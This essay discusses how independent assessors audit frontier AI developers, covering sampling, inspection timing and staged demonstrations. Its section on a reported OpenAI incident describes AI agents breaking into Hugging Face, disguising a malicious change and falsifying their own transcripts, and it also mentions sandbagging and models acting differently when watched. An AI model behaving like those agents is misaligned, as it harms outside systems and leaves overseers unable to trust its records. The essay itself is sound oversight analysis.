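A review can be right about everything it covers and still mislead people about the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen. Northfell might offer its public chatbot for review while using an internal model with weaker safeguards. The assessor might test N1 with a strict filter that engineers later loosen. Or the public service might be well defended, but a thief could copy the model from a badly guarded research server and run it without the safeguards.

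Brundage and colleagues want assessors to judge the company as a whole, including its models, computing hardware and the way it makes decisions. They also want assessors to be free to widen the scope of a review once it has begun, since some problems appear only then.

The assessor also needs criteria for what counts as enough evidence. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI that were detailed enough. The assessor would have to turn a phrase like "adequate testing" into something it can check, for instance that the biological-weapons test ran for at least two weeks on the final version of the model. It should write these criteria down before it sees any results, a practice scientists call pre-registration. Otherwise, if the test ran for only twelve days, the assessor may decide that was enough.

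### Documents and interviews

Northfell then sends its test reports, incident reports and records of release decisions. It may also send a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The assessor can use these documents to check whether Northfell has rules for the main risks and whether its evidence supports its argument. The assessor can't yet tell whether anybody follows the rules, because Northfell wrote the documents and chose which ones to send.

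Interviews help close this gap. If the rules let the head of safety stop a release, the assessor can ask her when she last did so, then ask the product managers separately what happened. If their accounts differ, the assessor knows which records to ask for next. Interviews are much less useful if Northfell picks the interviewees, so the assessor should choose names from the organization chart. Even a frank employee may be wrong, because people often believe a safeguard works when nobody has checked it.

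Northfell will worry that its secrets could reach a rival that uses the same assessor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. METR's *Our approach to security* (2026) describes how METR, as an assessor, sorts company data into four categories by sensitivity and uses information barriers to limit which staff can see it. Such precautions make developers more willing to share, but they also mean that fewer of the assessor's staff can notice a mistake.

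### Querying a model, inspecting its internals and examining records

Suppose Northfell claims that N1 cannot help a novice make a biological weapon and that it confirmed this before release. The assessor needs different kinds of access to check each part.

The assessor can check what N1 can do by sending it requests and reading the answers. This is called black-box access, and most outside evaluators get only this. If N1 gives working instructions, the assessor has proved that it can produce them. A failure is less conclusive, because the assessor may have asked badly, a filter may have blocked the answer, or the model may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. The assessor can rule out the filter by testing a version without safeguards, and can look for sandbagging in the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

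OpenAI provided this kind of access when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR received the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a setup guide and answers to a risk questionnaire. Even with this access, METR warned that its measurement of the model's skill at software tasks depended heavily on its own judgement about how to handle the data.

With white-box access, the assessor can also inspect the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while working on an answer). The assessor can look there for signs that the model is holding something back, or train it a little further to see whether an ability it seemed to lack is easy to bring out. Gray-box access gives the assessor only some of the internals. These checks can strengthen or weaken the claim about what N1 can do, but they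 don't show when Northfell tested the model or who saw the results.

The assessor needs Northfell's records and systems to check what the company did. Test logs and release approvals can show whether Northfell ran the test before the release or a week afterwards. Records of computing use may also reveal a model that Northfell left off its list. If its chips ran for 10 million hours and the declared work accounts for only 7 million, the assessor can ask what the other 3 million were for. Even complete records can't show that Northfell's test was a good one.

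The assessor must also check that the model it tested is the one customers use, for instance by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' answers. If the tests run on Northfell's computers, Northfell could save the questions and train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to do this without the assessor's consent. An assessor can also plant distinctive "canary" data among its questions, which may later reveal that a model was trained on them. A better solution would be a secure environment that hides the test from the developer and the developer's secrets from the assessor. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried software for this, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

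### Checking that safeguards operate

A safeguard can seem sound in a written description and still fail in use. The assessor could test Northfell's filter by sending a forbidden request through the ordinary product to see whether it is blocked. It could then look for the alert in Northfell's log and find out whether anyone responded. It could also repeat some of Northfell's own safety tests and compare the results. Northfell still runs the systems, but it has less control over this evidence than over a written description, as long as its staff don't know which requests come from the assessor.

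The assessor cannot repeat past decisions, so it has to rely on records of them. There may be too many records to read in full, in which case the assessor reads a sample. For example, suppose that Northfell requires a manager's approval whenever an employee asks for access to a model's files, and that it received 100,000 such requests last year.

If a share *d* of the records breaks the rule, one randomly chosen record complies with probability 1 − *d*. The chance that *n* of them all comply is (1 − *d*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one breach is

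1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ.

If 2% of the requests went through without approval, a random sample of 59 records would include at least one breach about 70% of the time, and a sample of 149 would include one 95% of the time. If only one request in a thousand broke the rule, the assessor would have to read 2,995 records for the same 95% chance of finding a breach.

If all 149 records comply, the assessor can say that it would probably have found a breach if 2% or more of the requests had broken the rule, but not that there were no breaches. Well over 1,000 unapproved requests could remain among the 100,000, and a thief needs only one. Sampling can therefore show whether staff routinely ignore a rule, but it can't reliably rule out a rare and disastrous exception.

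The calculation also assumes that the assessor recognizes every breach it reads. If half the breaches look normal, perhaps because a manager filled in the approval afterwards, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of 149 records falls from 95% to about 78%.

These figures don't apply if Northfell chooses the records. It could pick all 149 from the 98,000 that comply, leaving the assessor no chance of finding a breach, yet someone who knew only the sample size would still calculate a 95% chance. Northfell could also skew the sample without meaning to, because an employee who sends the tidiest files will tend to leave out the ones with missing approvals.

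The assessor should therefore draw the sample itself, from a complete list. If Northfell's list omits 10,000 requests that include 1,500 of the 2,000 breaches, a random sample of 149 from the list has only a 56% chance of containing a breach. The assessor can check the list against a source that Northfell's managers did not compile, such as the server's automatic log of who opened the files.

### From findings to publication

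For each finding, the assessor records the criterion, the evidence and the reasoning in enough detail for another assessor with the same access to check the work. If Northfell refused to show the assessor something and had no good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the assessor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors may do.

Northfell then sees the draft. This is fair and often makes the report more accurate, because Northfell may be able to produce an approval that the assessor thought was missing. But Northfell could also argue over the wording until "did not test" becomes "carried out limited testing". Brundage and colleagues propose letting the company respond only at set points, keeping a record of its objections and the assessor's answers, and sending unresolved disputes to arbitration or a similar process.

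Under the ISO/IEC rules, someone who took no part in the audit makes the final decision. That person may correct for an audit team that has grown too friendly with Northfell, but usually knows only what the team put in the file. If the team saw a selected set of records and didn't mention it, the person deciding can't allow for that.

Brundage and colleagues want the final report to cover the scope, anything the assessor left out, the level of assurance, the conclusions with the reasons for them, and recommendations. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full report. The public would get a summary, along with the assessor's statement that the summary is fair. In practice, the developer may control what the assessor can publish. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. METR disclosed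 this at the top of the post so readers could take it into account. In a certification scheme, a developer with this power of approval could hold back an unfavourable result.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much a reader can rely on an assessor's conclusions. This is useful because a three-week test and a year of unrestricted inspection could both end in the sentence "we found no serious problems". The levels describe the assessor's confidence in its findings, not the company's safety, so an assessor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

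| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | A claim it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Querying several versions of a model; chain of thought; selected documents; key staff | Three weeks of testing found no sign that this system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to bring out; practice that differs from the documents; hidden models |
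| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of logs; decision and computing records; staff in several departments | The company's test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release rules for this model | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and their internals; any process or decision; constant monitoring | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
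| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and several independent teams | The company has kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography |

An AAL-1 assessor relies largely on what the company tells it. An AAL-2 assessor relies mainly on evidence it gathered itself, but still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it. A certificate based on either level would be useful evidence that the company isn't careless, but rather weak evidence that it didn't deliberately stage what the assessor saw. The assessor has enough access to expose most concealment only at AAL-3.

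Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they were unsure of both dates. The paper's many authors included staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who know the work at first hand but whose organizations would benefit from more demand for it. The levels are expert judgements about what each kind of access ought to reveal, and nobody has yet run enough of these audits to measure how often each level misses a serious fault.

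Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost about 0.03% of the annual AI spending of a company at the FRONTIER Act's threshold for very large developers. Under that bill, assessors would judge whether such a company's precautions are adequate overall. An AAL-2 audit could support a cautious judgment, as long as the company was honest, but an AAL-1 audit could not support one at all, because it provides little information about anything beyond the system under test.

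### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. Their investigation involved most of the steps of a review, though it covered only one incident and could not end in a certificate. In their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators are unusually open about what went wrong during the investigation.

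The two sides agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. OpenAI set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and asked for the question of whether ExploitGym had contributed. In a shorter account with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, lists what the agreement left out, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether its planned repairs were adequate. A certifier would have needed answers to those questions. The investigators also could not look into whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

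The investigators planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and added about 200 more when they asked for broader data. OpenAI had chosen the 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators also received a copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate, but the full version arrived late on the last day.

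After the first visit, the investigators proposed a much broader set of data. They offered to go ahead without it if they could state the gap in their report. OpenAI chose that option because, it said, the full set would take substantial extra time to put together. During the second visit, in early August, the investigators tested how much they were missing. They took 100 random messages from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack, and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found the agents for only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

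OpenAI seems to have been looking for the most incriminating transcripts, but its selection still missed most of the attack. The investigators could measure the gap only because they could compare the transcripts with the message board. OpenAI then invited them back in mid-August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that had used the board. They already had some of these. This time they traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their collection, though not always to the exact action. Because some transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

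From the extra material, they concluded that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They did not learn until the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained commands or results that were not what they seemed. All the examples they found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler falsifications. An assessor of AI developers may therefore have to consider whether the models, as well as the managers, could have altered the records.

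The investigators could not query the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had shut that model down. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth.

Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 70 transcripts a day, many of them millions of words long or more. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and their errors were hard to spot. One agent overlooked a large amount of data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. When one of those agents disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine diagnostic,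 the summary did not make the deception clear.

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, although it had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. They did not catch it lying but were not confident they would have noticed. They also said they could not have done the work in the time available without it. A second model from a different developer could have repeated part of the analysis, and people could have checked a random sample of the first model's conclusions. Either would have helped, although the investigators found even spot checks difficult because the transcripts made little sense without a lot of context.

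OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by those conclusions, but admitted that while drafting the report and negotiating redactions they had kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. OpenAI published its own account of the incident on the same day, 26 August. The investigators had not seen it in advance or checked its claims.

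## How often to review and whether to give notice

The outside investigators came to OpenAI by invitation after an incident, on dates they had agreed with the company. A certification scheme needs rules set in advance for when assessors will come and how much notice the developer will get. Assessors can come on fixed dates, at random, or in response to events such as a new model or a security breach, or they can stay at the company all year.

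| Timing rule | What the developer can anticipate | What the assessor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | The day of the review, months ahead | Anything the developer does only between reviews |
| Random visits | That a visit may come, but not when | Faults during a long stretch in which no visit happens to fall |
| Reviews after an event | Reviews of new models, since the developer chooses its release dates, but not reviews after accidents | Slow decline without any single event, and incidents the developer hides |
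| Continuous presence | That someone is always there and, after a while, that person's habits | Projects nobody mentions, and faults the assessor has grown used to |

How much notice to give is a separate choice from how often to review. In the United States, hospital inspectors arrive unannounced, but they come 18 to 36 months after their last visit, so a hospital inspected last month can relax for more than a year, and one that has waited 35 months knows they will arrive within a month. Assessors can also have good reasons to give notice, since they may need a version of the model without safeguards, a secure room and an interview with someone who is often away.

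### One review a year, with and without warning

Suppose safe practice costs Northfell, the invented developer, 10 a month. The assessor reviews it once a year and can see only what is happening at the time. If the review is always in March, Northfell can spend 10 in March and nothing in the other eleven months. It passes and saves 110. A heavier penalty would make no difference, because the assessor never sees a month in which Northfell skips safe practice.

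Now suppose the assessor has a 1-in-12 chance of visiting in any month, which is still one visit a year on average. If Northfell skips a month, it saves 10 and has a 1-in-12 chance of being caught. Northfell therefore gains on average by skipping unless being caught costs it at least 120.

A drawback of random visits is that some years have none. The chance of a year without a visit is (11/12)¹², or about 35%. If one of Northfell's safeguards broke by accident in January, it could easily stay broken until the following year. The assessor could promise exactly one visit each year, on a random date, but then Northfell could relax as soon as the visit was over.

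Good records reduce the need for surprise visits, which are most useful for checking practices that leave no trace. Suppose server logs let an assessor detect a skipped month for up to five months afterwards. A skipped month then goes undetected only if there is no visit in that month or the next five. The chance of being caught rises from about 8% to 41%, and a penalty of about 25 is enough to deter skipping. If the logs went back a full year, even an announced annual review would catch every skipped month, provided nobody had altered them.

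### Learning and deterrence

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, work out when a regulator should inspect at random and when it should inspect on a schedule. In their model, a company's quality is either high or low and can change at any time. The company's effort makes high quality more likely, but the regulator can't observe that effort. The regulator can pay for an inspection, which reveals the company's current quality to everyone. There are no fines, but the company earns more when the public thinks well of it, so it wants its quality to be high when the inspector comes.

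Inspections have two purposes in this model. One is learning, since a regulator that knows a company's quality can make better decisions, such as whether to steer customers elsewhere. The other is deterrence, because a company that expects an inspection has a reason to keep up its effort.

If the regulator only wants to learn the company's quality, fixed inspection dates are best. A second inspection just after the first would add almost nothing to what the regulator knows. As that knowledge goes out of date, another inspection becomes worth the cost. Random dates would only make some inspections too early and others too late.

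If deterrence is all that matters, the regulator should inspect at random, with the same chance of a visit every day regardless of when the last one was. With fixed dates, a company has the least incentive to work just after a review, because the next one is far away and the company's quality may change before then anyway. The regulator has to schedule reviews close enough together to keep the company working even right after a review. Later in the cycle, the company has more incentive than it needs, so the regulator pays for more inspections than necessary.

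Varas and colleagues' formulas show how large the difference can be. Let *r* be the rate at which the company discounts future income, *λ* the rate at which quality changes, and *k* the cost of effort, and define *q* = *k*(*r* + *λ*)/*λ*. To keep the company working all the time, fixed reviews can be at most

ln(1/*q*) / (*r* + *λ*)

apart. Random visits must come at an average rate of at least

(*r* + *λ*)*q* / (1 − *q*).

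With *r* = 0.1, *λ* = 1 and *k* = 0.2, *q* is 0.22. If time is measured in years, the regulator needs either fixed reviews about every 1.4 years or random visits about every 3.2 years on average. Random visits therefore provide the same minimum incentive with fewer than half as many inspections.

When both purposes matter, the best policy may combine fixed and random timing. Each company gets a period free of inspections after its last one. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some companies immediately and puts the rest in a pool for random visits. Random timing becomes more attractive when inspections are expensive, when maintaining quality is expensive for the company, or when quality changes so quickly that a company could improve it just for a scheduled inspection. Fixed dates work better when inspections are cheap and the company has little temptation to slack.

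Varas and colleagues compare this with teaching, where random quizzes suit material that students could cram the night before and scheduled exams suit material that takes months to learn. The comparison works well for AI developers. Northfell could arrange overnight for someone to answer security alerts, so the assessor should check that without warning. It could not rebuild the security of its research servers in a week, so an announced review would be enough for those.

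In the model, an inspection reveals the truth, but an assessor who arrives at a frontier developer unprepared may learn very little. This is a reason to schedule the parts of a review that need weeks of technical work. Varas and colleagues also expect modest fines to strengthen the case for fixed dates, because fines give companies another reason to behave well.

A further assumption is that the regulator keeps its word. Inspections are costly, and a regulator that has promised random visits will be tempted to skip some, since nobody knows when they were due. A missed annual review is much easier to notice. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, study a regulator that cannot bind itself to its promises and find that fixed inspections achieve the most compliance. Their best policy also suspends the inspection cycle while a company is reporting its own non-compliance.

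A regulator with thousands of companies to inspect could show that it was keeping its promise by publishing the share it visited each year. This wouldn't work well for frontier developers. If there were six, each with a 1-in-12 chance of a visit each month, an honest lottery would average six visits a year but produce three or fewer in about one year in seven. Outsiders could not easily tell such a year from one in which the regulator skipped half its visits. Someone outside the agency could instead draw the dates, keep them sealed, and publish them at the end of the year.

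### When the certificate is older than the model

Suppose that Northfell releases a new model every two months, starting in January, and the assessor reviews the company when the January model comes out. Five of the year's six models then reach customers under a certificate based on evidence about an older model.

A second review in July would still leave four of the six releases unreviewed. Random visits wouldn't solve this, because the assessor would still see the same number of models. Reviewing every release would solve it in principle, but if a full review took two months, each report would arrive just as the next model replaced the one it described.

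The assessor could save full reviews for releases that change the risk substantially, but the developer might then keep each change small enough to avoid a review. For example, a rule might require a review whenever a model scores at least 10 points higher than its predecessor on a test of cyberattack skills. If each of Northfell's releases scores 4 points higher than the last, none of them triggers a review, even though the November model scores 20 points higher than the January one. The rule should instead compare each model with the last one the assessor reviewed. The July model, 12 points above January's, would then trigger a review.

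The certificate could also have two expiry dates. Findings about the company's procedures might last a year, while findings about a model would lapse when the company replaced it with a substantially more capable one. Customers could then see which findings were out of date, and Northfell would have a reason to book the next review early.

### Air pollution on unmonitored days

American air monitors provide good evidence of what happens when everyone knows the inspection dates. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides whether each county meets limits on particles in the air, and counties that fail face costly restrictions on local industry. Many monitors have run only one day in six, on a calendar the EPA published before each year began.

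Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites. It was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, roughly the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7% in counties where the previous month's readings had exceeded the annual limit. There was no gap in counties well below the limit or around sites with daily monitoring. When a monitor closed permanently, the gap around it disappeared.

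The difference between monitored and unmonitored days disappeared because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored, which suggests that someone had been holding it down on those days. Factories may have done some of this, but Zou also found that local governments were about 10% more likely to issue pollution warnings on monitored days, asking people to drive less and save energy. The officials responsible for clean air may therefore have been helping their counties game the schedule.

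Zou found no significant gap at sites that ran one day in three, so more frequent monitoring seemed a promising remedy. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), which covers 2014 to 2020, casts doubt on this. It found that pollution was about 9% higher when monitors at one-day-in-three sites were off. At daily sites it was about 4% higher, and the result for one-day-in-six sites was inconclusive. This is almost the opposite of Zou's pattern. The two analyses used different years and pollution estimates, which may explain part of the conflict.

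The result for daily sites probably has a different cause, because a daily monitor has no scheduled days off. It stops only when it breaks or someone switches it off, and a local agency could schedule maintenance for a day when it expects bad air. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) presents a statistical test for this behaviour. The EPA Office of Inspector General stresses that its results do not prove bad intent at any particular site. But among the sites with dirtier air when the monitor was off, 18% would have failed the standard instead of meeting it if the readings had included the difference.

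The EPA has agreed to stop publishing the calendar and give it only to monitoring agencies and their laboratories. It had kept the dates regular because a technician has to collect each filter by hand, which makes random dates more expensive. Restricting the calendar should make it harder for factories to plan around the monitoring dates, but local governments may still know them, and Zou's evidence suggests those governments contributed to the problem.

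The size of the gap near the legal limit can help AI assessors decide where to make surprise visits. A developer that barely passed its last review has the most to gain from performing well on the day of an assessment, so an assessor who can make only a few surprise visits should probably use them on such developers.

### Surprise visits to hospitals and workplaces

Once inspectors arrive, the people being inspected know about it, even if the visit was unannounced. Michael Barnett and co-authors tested whether this matters for patients, using unannounced week-long inspections at 1,984 American hospitals between 2008 and 2012. They compared patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, who were admitted during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before or after.

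Among about 245,000 patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of about 1.46 million patients admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.22. It was larger in major teaching hospitals, at 0.38 points. If the inspections caused the 0.12-point gap, they prevented roughly 290 deaths among patients admitted during inspection weeks.

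Infections and other measures of safety did not change significantly, so it is unclear what the staff did differently. The researchers suggest in Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny* that staff paid closer attention, and Barnett compares the effect to drivers slowing down when they see a police car. The improvement ended when the inspectors left, so they had probably seen somewhat better care than the hospitals usually gave, even though the visits were unannounced.

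*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a Danish trial of whether warning hospitals makes a difference, in which 23 public hospitals were randomly assigned to announced or unannounced inspections. Every hospital was given a date for a meeting with the inspectors and assumed that the inspection would take place in the two days before it. At 11 hospitals it did, but at the other 12 the inspectors came about three months early.

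The inspectors made 16,202 ratings on 113 indicators. Hospitals fully met the standard in 96.0% of ratings after an unannounced visit and 96.5% after an announced one. The unannounced group did an estimated 0.6 points worse, with a confidence interval from 2.5 points worse to 1.3 points better. The trial found no evidence that unannounced visits expose more faults, and it looks unlikely that the effect in these hospitals is as large as the five points the researchers had planned for.

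But the hospitals had little reason to make themselves look better for the inspectors. The researchers had agreed that the results would not be public or affect accreditation, so managers who knew the date could safely ignore it. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge this, and they mention an Australian pilot in which more organizations were likely to fail when inspectors came at short notice. The Danish result is weak evidence that notice is harmless when a developer's certificate is worth $100 million.

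*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied what happened after inspections by comparing 409 California workplaces randomly chosen for safety inspections with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment or harmed sales.

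Varas and colleagues cite this as evidence that random inspections deter bad behaviour, but the study doesn't really test that. Both groups had faced the possibility of a random inspection, so any effect of the threat should have been the same in both. Levine and colleagues measured how an actual visit affected the inspected workplace. An announced visit might have worked equally well if the inspector found the same hazards.

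The four studies make different comparisons, so they disagree less than they seem to. Zou and Barnett each compare periods with and without observation and find better behaviour under observation. Ehlers and colleagues compare two groups that were both under observation, in a trial with nothing at stake, and find no difference. Levine and colleagues compare workplaces that had a visit with workplaces that did not.

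The studies also differ on whether improvements last. The hospitals in Barnett's study went back to normal within weeks, while the workplaces in Levine's had fewer injuries after the inspector had gone. One possible explanation is that a guard fitted to a dangerous machine stays there, but a doctor's extra attention doesn't. Similarly, a visit to Northfell might permanently fix a badly protected server, while any improvement in how staff read safety alerts might last only a week. The assessor needs to return more often, and with less warning, to check how staff work.

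### Evaluators who stay

If people behave better under observation, one option is to observe them continuously. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 to place outside evaluators inside frontier developers, and that Anthropic has given METR this kind of access. Embedded evaluators could see each new model before its release and might notice within days a change in practice that a yearly reviewer would miss.

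Contact with staff may be the greatest advantage of working on site. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors can get as little done with a million documents as with none. He said they mainly need access to people. Someone who works in the building can learn which engineer to ask and may hear about a problem before anybody writes it down.

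But that closeness can make evaluators reluctant to criticize. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, have Friday drinks with the staff, and then find it hard to write harshly about people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Neither offers data on how often this happens, but it is plausible and doesn't require bribery.

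The earlier example shows how close an embedded evaluator can get to a developer before she becomes less useful than random visits. Suppose she notices half of the months in which Northfell skips its safe practice. If she reports every lapse she notices, a penalty of 20 is enough to deter skipping, compared with 120 under random visits. If friendship leads her to report only one in ten, the chance of being caught falls to 5% and the penalty has to be 200. She deters Northfell better than random visits do as long as she reports more than one in six of the lapses she notices, so an embedded evaluator can be somewhat too friendly and still be worth having.

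Money can add to the pressure. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines private firms that operate air-monitoring stations in Chinese cities. The firms do not choose their cities or work in their home cities, but some later sign other contracts with the city they monitor. Measured air pollution dropped noticeably around the time of these deals. The air may have become cleaner, but the paper's title suggests that the firms were captured. This is a good reason to adopt the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that developers have no other significant business with their evaluators.

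Continuous monitoring can also help the company being monitored if it can see the data collected. The EPA Office of Inspector General describes a company in Texas that received readings from a nearby air monitor every five minutes. A news organization reported allegations that the company used them to adjust its emissions and keep the readings down. Oklahoma gave the same company similar access and withdrew it after receiving a similar allegation. If an embedded evaluator works on Northfell's computers, Northfell's managers could see which files she opens and guess what she will ask about next. She should be able to examine records in a way that the teams under review can't track.

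In August 2026, researchers at Transluce reported that frontier models behave slightly differently depending on who the user seems to be. When the user appeared to work for an AI company, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. An evaluator with an employee's account might therefore see a more careful model than customers do, so she should send some of her tests through ordinary customer accounts. Chiodo also wants evaluators to sample a model's behavior when it has no sign that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that reading random conversations would not reveal new problems before they happen.

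Rotating evaluators is the obvious way to keep them from becoming friends with the staff they evaluate. A team of six could replace two members every four months, so that nobody stayed longer than a year and most of the team always knew the company. People from outside this resident team could carry out the annual review and the surprise visits, and check whether the team had missed or softened anything. Finding enough evaluators would be difficult. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because nobody can audit work they don't understand. With so few qualified people, a strict rotation could soon send evaluators back to companies where they already have friends.

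## Staged demonstrations and prepared tests

Well-timed visits by an independent assessor do little good if the developer has arranged what the assessor sees. A staged demonstration is evidence arranged to make a developer's practices look better in a review than they ordinarily are. A developer can stage one by showing only its best results, training a model for the questions it expects, submitting a version its customers never get, or leaving out what went wrong. None of these methods requires forgery, and the rules of the test may allow them.

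A company can prepare for a review without staging it. If Northfell repairs a weak filter the week before the assessor comes and keeps it repaired, the review has made the company safer. The repair becomes staging if engineers bring the old filter back afterwards, because the assessor has then certified a filter the company no longer uses.

### What a pass is worth after staging

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much damage staging does. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds that a developer is safe after a pass are

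(odds before the test) × (pass rate of safe developers / pass rate of unsafe developers).

In the earlier example, 60% of applicants were safe, and the test passed 95% of the safe ones and 20% of the unsafe ones. A pass raised the odds that an applicant was safe from 1.5 to about 7.1, or an 88% chance.

Now suppose staging raises the pass rate of unsafe developers from 20% to 70%. The ratio of the pass rates falls from 95/20, or 4.75, to 95/70, or about 1.36, and the odds that a certified developer is safe are only about 2 to 1. That is a 67% chance, compared with 60% for a randomly chosen applicant. Among 100 applicants, the number of unsafe developers with certificates rises from 8 to 28. Customers who don't know about the staging will still believe that a certified developer has an 88% chance of being safe.

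Staging also makes a failure less informative. Without staging, 3 safe developers and 32 unsafe ones fail, so a developer that fails has about a 9% chance of being safe. With staging, the 3 safe developers still fail but only 12 unsafe ones do, so that chance rises to 20%.

Adding a second check that nobody can stage would fix most of this problem. If it has the original pass rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, passing both raises the odds that the developer is safe from about 2 to 1 to about 9.7 to 1, or a 91% chance. An assessor with little money should therefore probably spend it on a small test that the developer can't prepare for, even if the main test has to be shorter.

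### Showing the best of many attempts

An unsafe developer can raise its chance of passing from 20% to about 70% without faking any results. Suppose Northfell makes several slightly different variants of an unsafe model, each with a 20% chance of passing by luck. If Northfell can test them in private and submit one that passed, its chance of having at least one to submit is 1 − 0.8ⁿ for *n* variants, which is 67% with five variants and 74% with six.

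The best-documented case of this practice comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by an organization now called LMArena. Visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score, which reflects what people like and has little to do with safety. But a high rank brings a company publicity, much as a certificate would.

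*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies had been testing several private variants at once without having to publish all the scores. The researchers had asked the organizers why one of their own models seemed to appear less often than its rivals, and learned about the private testing in the discussions that followed. They then collected random comparisons from the site and tracked which company each private model belonged to. From January to March 2025, they counted 10 private models from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

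Every score is partly luck, because it depends on which visitors happened to vote. The highest of several scores therefore tends to be one that luck has raised. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of one model without telling the organizers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

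LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was within the expected statistical noise. That is true, but a company exploits this noise when it keeps the best of many scores. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which corresponds to a standard error of roughly 10, so the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

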